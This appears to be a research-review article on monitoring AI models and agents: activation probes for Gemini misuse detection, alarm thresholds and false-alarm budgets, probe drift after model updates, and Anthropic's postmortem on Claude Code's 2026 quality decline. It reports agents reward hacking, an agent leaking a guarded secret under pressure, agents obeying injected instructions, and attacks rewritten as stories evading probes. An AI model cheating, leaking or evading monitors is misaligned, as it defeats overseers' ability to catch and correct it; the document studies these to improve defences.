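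The table compares the probes with language models prompted to classify the request. The weighted error covers all nine test sets, including short prompts, conversations and attempts to evade detection. The team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on legitimate security questions at 2, both to choose the alarm threshold and to calculate the final score.

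| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, long training texts added | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
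| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

As in the made-up example, averaging the scores hid almost every long attack, while methods that relied on brief peaks raised too many false alarms. The moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

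Adding long texts to the training data solved the problem for the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for such texts don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe. Probes that used rolling means came close to the same accuracy when trained only on short texts, and the team chose this design for its further experiments.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It started from an attention probe, generated about 2,500 designs, and independently arrived at something similar to MultiMax. The final design performed about as well as rolling means, with no statistically significant difference.

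In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than any of the probes, although the paper claims in places that its probes outperform language models. The uncertainty is large, so it is fairer to say, as the paper also does, that the probes perform comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost. The paper estimates that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

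The probes did worse against attempts to evade them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling-means probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. On attacks that developed over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google used these findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, however, so they don't show how well the deployed probes work.

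### Using a language model only for uncertain cases

A probe can handle the easy cases and leave the uncertain ones to a language model, an arrangement called a cascade. A cascade needs two thresholds. For example, the software could clear prompts that score 0.1 or less, flag those that score 0.9 or more, and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To choose the thresholds, the team started with a system that sends every prompt to Flash. They then used the probe instead of Flash for the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts, starting where this added the least error per Flash call avoided. Sometimes the error fell, because the probe was right where Flash was wrong.

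The resulting cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. It sent less than a tenth of prompts to Flash; the paper gives both 8% and about 3% for the best setting. The confidence intervals overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash, but it is clearly cheaper.

A similar arrangement might reduce the cost of systems that monitor agents, such as the one OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Astra. A probe could in principle select which steps a language model reviews. The probe would have to be good at detecting misbehaviour, though, because the language model would never receive the steps that the probe wrongly cleared.

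### Running a thousand probes

A company may want separate probes for many kinds of misbehaviour. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) measured the overhead of running up to 1,000 of them alongside Gemma-2-9B on a single graphics processor.

Their own probes are small logical rules. Each one converts the features of a sparse autoencoder to yes-or-no values and combines a few of them with operations such as AND and OR. For example, one probe that sorts support tickets assigns a ticket to human resources if either of two features is active. A person can read the whole rule, but the feature descriptions come from another model and are sometimes vague or wrong.

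On 24 text-classification tasks, rules with at most five operations were right 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 83.8% for the best conventional probes on activations. Each rule needed about 26 kilobytes of memory, while the smallest conventional probe needed 113.

The table shows the effect of running 1,000 probes that use every token and all 42 layers. The cache holds information about earlier tokens, and its capacity limits how many requests the model can handle at once. The delay is for the slowest 1% of cases at eight requests per second. A dash means the researchers did not run that test.

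| Type of probe | Output speed kept | Cache capacity kept | Increase in delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch rules | 97.1% | 99.8% | 5.5% |
| Linear, computed as each layer runs | 95.8% | 99.3% | 8.4% |
| Linear, with activations stored first | 85.1% | 76.5% | – |
| Small neural network | 81.3% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1% | 72.2% | 95.5% |

Ordinary linear probes add almost as little overhead as the GateWatch rules, provided the software computes their scores as each layer runs instead of storing the activations first. A firm could therefore run many simple probes without special rules. When the probes used only one layer and the last token, the model kept at least 95% of its speed with every type of probe.

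These figures measure the computational overhead of 1,000 monitors, not how well they would work. The researchers built 48 real GateWatch probes and used synthetic ones for the other 952. Most of the comparison probes had random weights, which does not affect their overhead. Spanioli and David did not test live agents.

The accuracy results also suggest that the rules may not suit some monitoring tasks. The rules beat sparse-autoencoder probes by 2.6 percentage points on average when the answer depended on which concepts a text contained. Results varied within that group, with the rules better at recognising sad tweets and worse at recognising spam. When the answer depended on how parts of a text relate to each other, the rules did worse than the probes by 5.6 percentage points on average. Checking whether an approval is consistent with a goods receipt is closer to this second kind of task.

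### From users' requests to agents' own cheating

Google's deployed probes and the experiments on reward hacking use similar methods for different purposes. The Gemini paper covers only what users write, in one area of misuse. Spanioli and David likewise describe Google's and Anthropic's work on probes in user-facing systems as detecting misuse and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). None of these papers reports that a developer uses probes in production to detect cheating by an agent, though a developer might do so without publishing it.

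Researchers are working on this second use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that difference-in-means probes easily detect reward hacking in coding environments for agents. It presents the method as a step towards monitoring production systems and leaves to future work the problem of models trained to evade probes. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite a study in which probes caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors missed.

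*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe based on the Gemini work to detect cheating during reinforcement learning. Its main probes are trained on related datasets rather than on examples of the specific loophole the model can exploit. This is realistic, because a developer who knew about the loophole could close it. But the probe is used during training, where a missed cheat affects the model's next update rather than a customer.

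Agents' behaviour is harder to label than users' requests. Security experts can read a prompt and decide whether the user is asking for an attack. To label an agent's run, someone has to establish what the agent did and sometimes whether it had permission. Cheating may also be rare in ordinary work, so researchers often produce examples by training models to cheat or giving them impossible tasks. A probe that works on those examples may not work on an agent that processes invoices and takes a shortcut on one in a thousand.

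The evidence also appears at a different point. A harmful request is in the prompt from the start, so a probe can assess it before the model answers, but an agent may decide to cheat after hours of honest work. The Gemini team did not test whether a probe could flag a response partway through. The first reward-hacking study used activations from the model's own reasoning, but only over spans of about 512 tokens or fewer, and it averaged the scores. Over a trace of 100,000 tokens, the same averaging could hide a brief cheat, just as it hid the long attacks on Gemini. Scoring each step separately, as Wilhelm and Kao did, would avoid much of this problem.

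## From a probe score to a usable alarm

Turning a probe's score into an alarm requires choosing a threshold. This is harder for an agent than for a single prompt, because an agent takes many steps and the monitor can raise a false alarm at any of them. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited activation monitors on four benchmarks to test whether good scores produced usable alarms. Several of the monitors were good at separating cases that should raise an alarm from cases that should not, but none met Gao's standard for an alarm.

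### Why AUROC doesn't give a threshold

An alarm may send an invoice to a person for review, block a payment or stop the agent, so a false alarm interrupts harmless work. An operator therefore needs to set a false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of harmless tasks it can tolerate interrupting, and then choose the threshold that catches the most bad tasks within that budget. The budget has to count whole tasks rather than steps, because a reviewer has to check the whole flagged invoice whichever step set off the alarm.

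AUROC gives neither number. It averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag half of all harmless work. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92 score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, which looks good, but a threshold low enough to catch even one harmful case also flags those 8 harmless ones. An operator who can accept false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases would therefore catch no harmful ones.

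The budget also depends on how often the monitor decides. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a paper on industrial plants, gives the example of a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. For that detector, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

Some monitors can't meet a strict limit on false alarms at any threshold that still raises alarms. If a language model grades runs from 0 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless runs a 10, the operator has to accept a false-alarm rate of at least 3% or have no alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this minimum rate a saturation floor.

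### Results on four benchmarks

Gao's four benchmarks test different predictions. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor decides whether an input describes a high-stakes situation. In LASR, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool result the agent has read. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts before each action whether an agent will fail its task in a web application for managing customers. Only AgentDojo tests for a harmful action by an agent, and none of the four covers reward hacking.

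For each monitor, Gao set one threshold for a 5% budget and another for a 10% budget, using harmless cases that were not used to train the probe. The thresholds stayed fixed during the test. "Combined" monitors in the table use both activations and features of the text.

| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | Detection, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Detection, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
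|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, average over all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

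The monitors for Models Under Pressure and LASR missed a quarter to a third of cases, or slightly more, at the 5% setting. Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both settings. That minimum is a project rule, and a company might reasonably accept a lower rate.

The first of these results looks better when read with the false-alarm columns. On Models Under Pressure, the monitor caught 64.2% of cases while flagging only 0.7% of harmless ones, far below the 5% budget. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so the threshold had to be very cautious. With more harmless cases, Gao could have lowered it and caught more. LASR had 372 harmless cases for this purpose, and its monitor still missed more than a fifth of refusals while using nearly all of its 10% budget.

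In the LASR data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data. But detection at the 5% setting was about the same, at 71%, on the other 762.

On AgentDojo, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as unsafe if the agent carried out the planted instruction in at least one attempt, and as caught if the monitor flagged at least one of those attempts. The AUROC instead counts each attempt separately.

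Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases. AgentDojo had 38, so Gao labels its results as having insufficient support. Two more cases would have made little difference. If the monitor's true detection rate were 10%, it would miss all 38 cases less than 2% of the time. But this was a secondary monitor, and the result depends on grouping ten attempts. With one attempt per case, the combined monitor caught 2 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and 9 of 14 at the 10% setting.

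At the 10% setting, by contrast, the main AgentDojo monitors flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases, about twice the budget. This probably wasn't chance, because a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of only 0.17% if the test cases had resembled those Gao used to set the threshold. The two sets contained different user tasks. A monitor that read only text also flagged 20.0%, so the mismatch is not specific to activations. A company could have the same problem when it gives its agent a new kind of work.

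An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between types of work. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless AgentDojo cases but 14.3% of those set in Slack. If most false alarms came from one department's invoices, its staff might soon ignore the alarms.

A probe with a higher AUROC can still be a worse alarm on the same data. In an exploratory experiment on LASR, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% setting failed, with detection falling from 71.9% to 57.4%.

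### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps, and an invoice takes ten steps. The chance that one step passes without an alarm is 0.95. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or 59.9%. The chance of at least one false alarm on the invoice is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 40.1%

Over 20 steps, the figure is 64.2%. To keep a ten-step task within a 5% budget, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

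Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If an unusual invoice sets off an alarm at one step, it will probably do so at others too, and repeated alarms on one task still interrupt only that task. With ten steps per task and an alarm rate of 5% per step, the rate per task can range from 5%, if all ten steps always raise an alarm together, to 50%, if no two alarms ever fall on the same task. An operator can't work out the rate per task from the rate per step alone, so it has to count the tasks that raise alarms.

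*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) provides such a count. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that it was instructed never to share. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refused several times before giving in. A probe scored each of the first agent's model calls before the agent wrote anything.

On Qwen3-32B, an open model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. With a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in ordinary episodes, it caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret. But an episode in which the agent never gave in typically had 23 calls. If each call independently had a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, alarms would have interrupted 69% of these episodes. The probe interrupted 59%.

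That might be acceptable if each alarm only sends a message to a reviewer, but not if it stops the agent. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one harmless episode in twenty had an alarm, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaks. That result is somewhat optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes. With a threshold chosen on the training episodes, the probe raised an alarm in 29% of harmless test episodes instead of 5%.

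### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless tasks

An operator can set a threshold without any examples of misbehaviour, as long as it has enough harmless tasks. It records the monitor's highest score at any step of each task. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest of these scores and raise an alarm only above it.

This threshold is too low if more than 5% of future harmless tasks would exceed it. For that to happen, every task in the sample must have come from the lower 95% of harmless scores. The chance of this is 0.95 for one task and 0.95^m for m independent tasks. To be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough, the operator needs

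0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The smallest whole number is 59. The same calculation gives the minimum for other budgets:

| False-alarm budget per task | Independent harmless tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, too few even for the 10% budget. Gao therefore set no threshold and reported no error rates. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, which would have looked like good performance if reported.

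Ten runs of the same invoice don't count as ten tasks here, because their scores are likely to be similar. The tasks must also resemble those the agent will get in future. AgentDojo had 100 harmless cases for setting its thresholds, more than enough by this calculation, but its false-alarm rate still exceeded the 10% limit because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

The minimum of 59 tasks is also a poor target. Setting the threshold at the highest of 59 scores produces a false-alarm rate of 1/60, or 1.7%, on average. The operator gives up most of its 5% allowance as a safety margin, so the monitor misses more bad tasks. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. With 372 cases, Gao could put the 5% threshold for LASR at the twelfth-highest score. However many harmless tasks the operator has, it also needs examples of bad tasks to estimate how many the monitor will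 catch.

### When bad tasks are rare

This illustrative example uses the 64.2% detection rate from Models Under Pressure and assumes that false alarms reach the 5% limit. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks and misbehaves in 50 of them.

| | Tasks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks | 50 | 50 × 0.642 ≈ 32 |
| Harmless tasks | 9,950 | 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498 |
| Total | 10,000 | 530 |

Only 32 of 530 alarms, or 6%, are real. Reviewers would open about 16 harmless tasks for every bad one they found, and 18 bad tasks would pass without an alarm.

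The same monitor would look excellent on a test set where half of the tasks are bad, because 93% of its alarms would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that benchmarks contain a far larger share of misuse than real traffic does. In Raghav's test, 24% of flagged calls were real leaks, but another agent was pressing for the secret throughout, so that percentage would be lower in ordinary work.

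Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the remaining bad tasks. Even with perfect detection, only 50 of 548 alarms (9%) would be real. With the 0.7% false-alarm rate that Gao measured on Models Under Pressure, about a third of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%, and certifying a threshold that strict takes more than 900 independent harmless tasks.

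### What activations can add to a full record

A model computes its activations from its input, so a complete record of the input already contains, in principle, whatever the activations contain. Gao states this formally. Let O be the full record up to the moment of the prediction, including what the model has written so far. The model's weights are fixed, so its activations are some function of that record, A = f(O). Any alarm rule h that uses activations is then also a rule that uses the record:

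h(A) = h(f(O))

Let Y be the outcome that the monitor predicts. Then I(Y; A | O) = 0, so the activations A add no information about the outcome once the whole record O is known. An ideal monitor that read the record would do at least as well as any probe.

The argument holds only if the record is complete. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation, the vector they added was not in the text, so someone reading the text could not be sure of recovering everything in the activations. Nobody adds a vector in ordinary use, but a company's log may omit the model's hidden reasoning or the parts of the context that the harness removed. A probe could then pick up information that is missing from the log.

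Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one because they have to learn what to look for from limited examples and with limited computing power. A probe can help if the model has already learned some of this. At the 5% setting, adding activations to Gao's text monitor raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR, but did not improve it on AgentDojo.

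A probe may need fewer labelled examples than a text classifier, but Gao did not vary the amount of training data to test this. Raghav's results suggest that the probe's advantage can be small. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same labelled calls reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe. A commercial language model not trained on those calls reached only 0.75. Most of the probe's lead over the language model therefore came from labelled examples, which a company could also use to train a text monitor.

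The saving in computation is clearer, as it was with the Gemini probes. Reading one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request, while Gao's text monitors for LASR and AgentDojo relied on predictions from a separate 14-billion-parameter model.

A probe can also warn before the model writes anything, as can a classifier that reads the input text, but the warning may come only just in time. In Raghav's development data, the probe's AUROC on Qwen3-32B was 0.96 for the call that leaked the secret, 0.75 one call earlier, and 0.53 for whether the episode would end in a leak. Such a probe could be used to hold back a message, but not to identify an agent that would leak the secret several rounds later. It also flagged many cases in which the agent was allowed to share the secret, so it seems to detect an upcoming disclosure more than an upcoming rule violation.

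Monitors that use only the trace can also give warnings. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the recorded steps of agents' runs, labelled only by whether each run eventually succeeded. They set thresholds using successful runs, aiming for a false alarm in no more than 10% of them. Across four benchmarks, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs on average, and its first alarms generally came earlier than those of the older methods tested. The monitor predicts failure, not misbehaviour. In a separate check on a set of retail tasks, the researchers found rule violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful.

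### Probes after a model update

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the model changes, because the probe's weights fit the original model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after various model updates. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse.

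The table shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and how often it ended up below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.75% |
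| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with a drop of at least 0.05 in 57.1% of tests, compared with 7.9% for the refusal probes. Small drops in AUROC again came with larger drops in detection. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss across all updates was only 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

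Fine-tuning seems to move the relevant information within the activations without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance. Another repair takes less effort and needs no labels. It involves running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the converted activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair, although Duan counted recovering just half of the loss, or raising the AUROC above 0.70, as a success. A company would have to save the old model or its activations to use this method.

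In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to build probes that depend less on one model's internal layout. Their probes use the angles between an example's activations and those of several hundred fixed reference examples, which any model can process, instead of the activations themselves. In a test that followed Duan's method, these probes held up better after fine-tuning than standard ones. They often worked on entirely different models too, but not reliably. On GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probes that predicted whether a mathematical answer would be correct did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.52, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79.

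Both papers tested models on fixed sets of prompts and questions, so they don't show how quickly a probe becomes unreliable on an agent in production. Still, they give a company good reason to retest its probes and thresholds after any fine-tuning.

### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

An accurate alarm can still do harm if the agent responds badly to being interrupted. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) tested this with a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. The critic is not an activation probe, but the same problem would arise with any monitor that interrupts an agent.

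The critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5% in the best of four versions. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, it fell from 46.7% to 16.7%. The success rate of an agent using GLM-4.7 did not fall on HotPotQA in the best version. On ALFWorld, where agents usually fail, the best version raised the success rate of Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6%.

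These differences follow from how often the agent fails without help. Let p be its failure rate, r the share of failing tasks that the interventions rescue, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that they spoil. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, the interventions rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes, so they could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the interventions brought a small gain.

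Even perfect prediction would have raised success rates by only four to eight points across the three models. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. Running each task twice and choosing the better result had more potential, but this is rarely practical when an agent takes actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

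Under this formula, intervening is hard to justify for an agent that rarely goes wrong. In the earlier example with 10,000 tasks, suppose intervening rescues 16 of the 32 bad tasks the monitor catches. It then does more harm than good if it spoils more than 16 of the 498 harmless tasks it interrupts, or about 3%. This calculation treats all failures as equally serious. A company might gladly delay a hundred correct payments to stop one fraudulent one, but it should make that tradeoff deliberately.

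Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interventions, before a company lets a monitor interrupt its agent. If one task in 200 is bad, a trial of 50 tasks has about a 78% chance of containing no bad ones. A trial without bad tasks would show how much good work the interventions spoil, but the company would need to construct bad tasks to find out how many the interventions rescue.

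## How Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026

An agent can also get worse at its ordinary work without cheating or breaking a rule. Each run looks normal apart from a few more mistakes, so the decline is visible only when someone compares many runs over time. This happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2026. Users began complaining in early March, and on 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made.

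The model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces all three faults to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its system prompt, settings and conversation history. The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, but not companies that called the models directly through Anthropic's API with their own harness.

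### Three changes on different schedules

| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting influences how long the model reasons. At the old default, "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. The tests detected the loss of capability in this case, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users.

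Anthropic introduced the length limit because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. It added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing individual lines from the prompt and repeating the tests to measure each line's effect. It used a wider set of tests than before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

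If a company runs enough tests, one will show a drop by chance. A drop in both models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic doesn't state how many tasks the test contained or whether 3% means percentage points. Anthropic also released the new prompt line on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a customer who compared results before and after 16 April could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

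### How the agent lost its reasons

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so the harness resends the conversation with each one, including the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, and normally the model's own earlier reasoning. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of this input in a cache. After a period of inactivity, they delete the copy and have to process the whole conversation again on the next call.

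Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, so that there would be less text to process, and then go back to keeping the reasoning as usual. Because of the bug, the harness instead instructed the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning on every request for the rest of the session.

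Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks the agent to correct the rounding on invoices. The agent finds that the payroll program uses the same rounding function, reasons that it must leave that function alone, and writes a separate one for invoices. On the next turn, the programmer asks for a test, and the agent reasons about the test. The programmer then asks it to remove duplicate code. The agent can still read both functions and its own edits, but its reasoning about payroll is gone. The two functions now look like duplicates, so it merges them and changes how the company calculates wages.

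No tool fails in this example, and the agent can describe the merge accurately in its output text. A reviewer would see the mistake only if they knew why there were two functions. But a harness that logged lost context would have shown the earlier reasoning disappearing on every turn.

The loss was worse if the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool. That message started a new turn, so the agent lost even the reasoning behind the step it was carrying out.

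The bug also made sessions more expensive. A cache can reuse only the part of a conversation before the first change, and the harness kept deleting earlier passages. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A company that logged how many input tokens came from the cache might have noticed the fault before anyone recognised the forgetfulness.

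### How the bug passed review

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone resumed after an hour's break, a case that test suites can easily leave out. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

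Anthropic called these resumed sessions a corner case. But in a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. He had 11 resumed sessions open as he wrote. He is only one user, but Anthropic could have checked its usage data to see how common this was.

Users noticed that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic at first could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback, because the changes affected different people at different times. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

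Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing its computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies ever degrading its models on purpose. In its postmortem, Anthropic acknowledges that the lower effort setting saved tokens and that the reasoning deletion was meant to cut the cost of resuming a session. So saving resources was part of the motive for both changes, even if Anthropic did not expect the loss of quality that followed.

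The outside figures in Nolan's article don't show how large that loss was. The head of a security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article doesn't include the team's method. Another company, Veracode, compared two models and found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, and to continue the ablations. It said it would gradually roll out any change that might make the agent less capable, after a "soak period" for problems to emerge before the full release.

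Anthropic is also improving Code Review, a tool in which a model examines proposed changes to software. When Anthropic gave the tool the faulty changes and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew these changes were faulty, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise on sound changes.

### Laurenzo's audit of the logs

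Three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub that included an analysis of months of Claude Code logs. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the complaint to 2 April. The full analysis is in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), where benvanik describes it as Claude's work based on his own data, so the logs seem to come mainly from one engineer's work on four projects.

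The audit covers 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. It is independent of Anthropic, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it, and it ends with a request for more time to think. Its counts are more useful than its explanations. The table shows the main counts, with a dash where the audit gives no figure.

| Measure | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8–23 March |
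|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Rewrites of a whole file, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are process measures, which describe how an agent works rather than whether its results are correct. They all moved in the direction users complained about. An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the code around the edit, and the audit gives examples of new code inserted between a function and the comment that explains it.

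InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in the audit. The dates fit less well, because reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, about two weeks before the first of Anthropic's changes. The logs end six days after the caching bug began and two weeks before the length limit was introduced, so they contain no evidence about the limit.

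A change of model may explain much of the February drop. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, that Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code on 9 February. It came with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. If that date is right, most of the audit's good period came before the new model, so the table partly compares two different models.

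The agent's work also changed. The engineer went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to sometimes running ten or more in March. The percentages in the audit imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the last. Even within the good period, reads per edit dropped from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second. The agent probably did get worse, but without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can separate its decline from the changes in its work.

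The postmortem leaves several of the audit's other claims unconfirmed:

| Claim in the audit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Quality fell as Anthropic began to hide the model's reasoning in March | Cherny says that the setting changes only what users see and does not shorten the reasoning |
| Reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February | The audit estimated this from another field in the logs; the postmortem covers only changes from March onwards |
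| Anthropic varies the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers | The audit's own data are mixed, with less reasoning outside working hours in March; Anthropic says that the servers running the model were unaffected |
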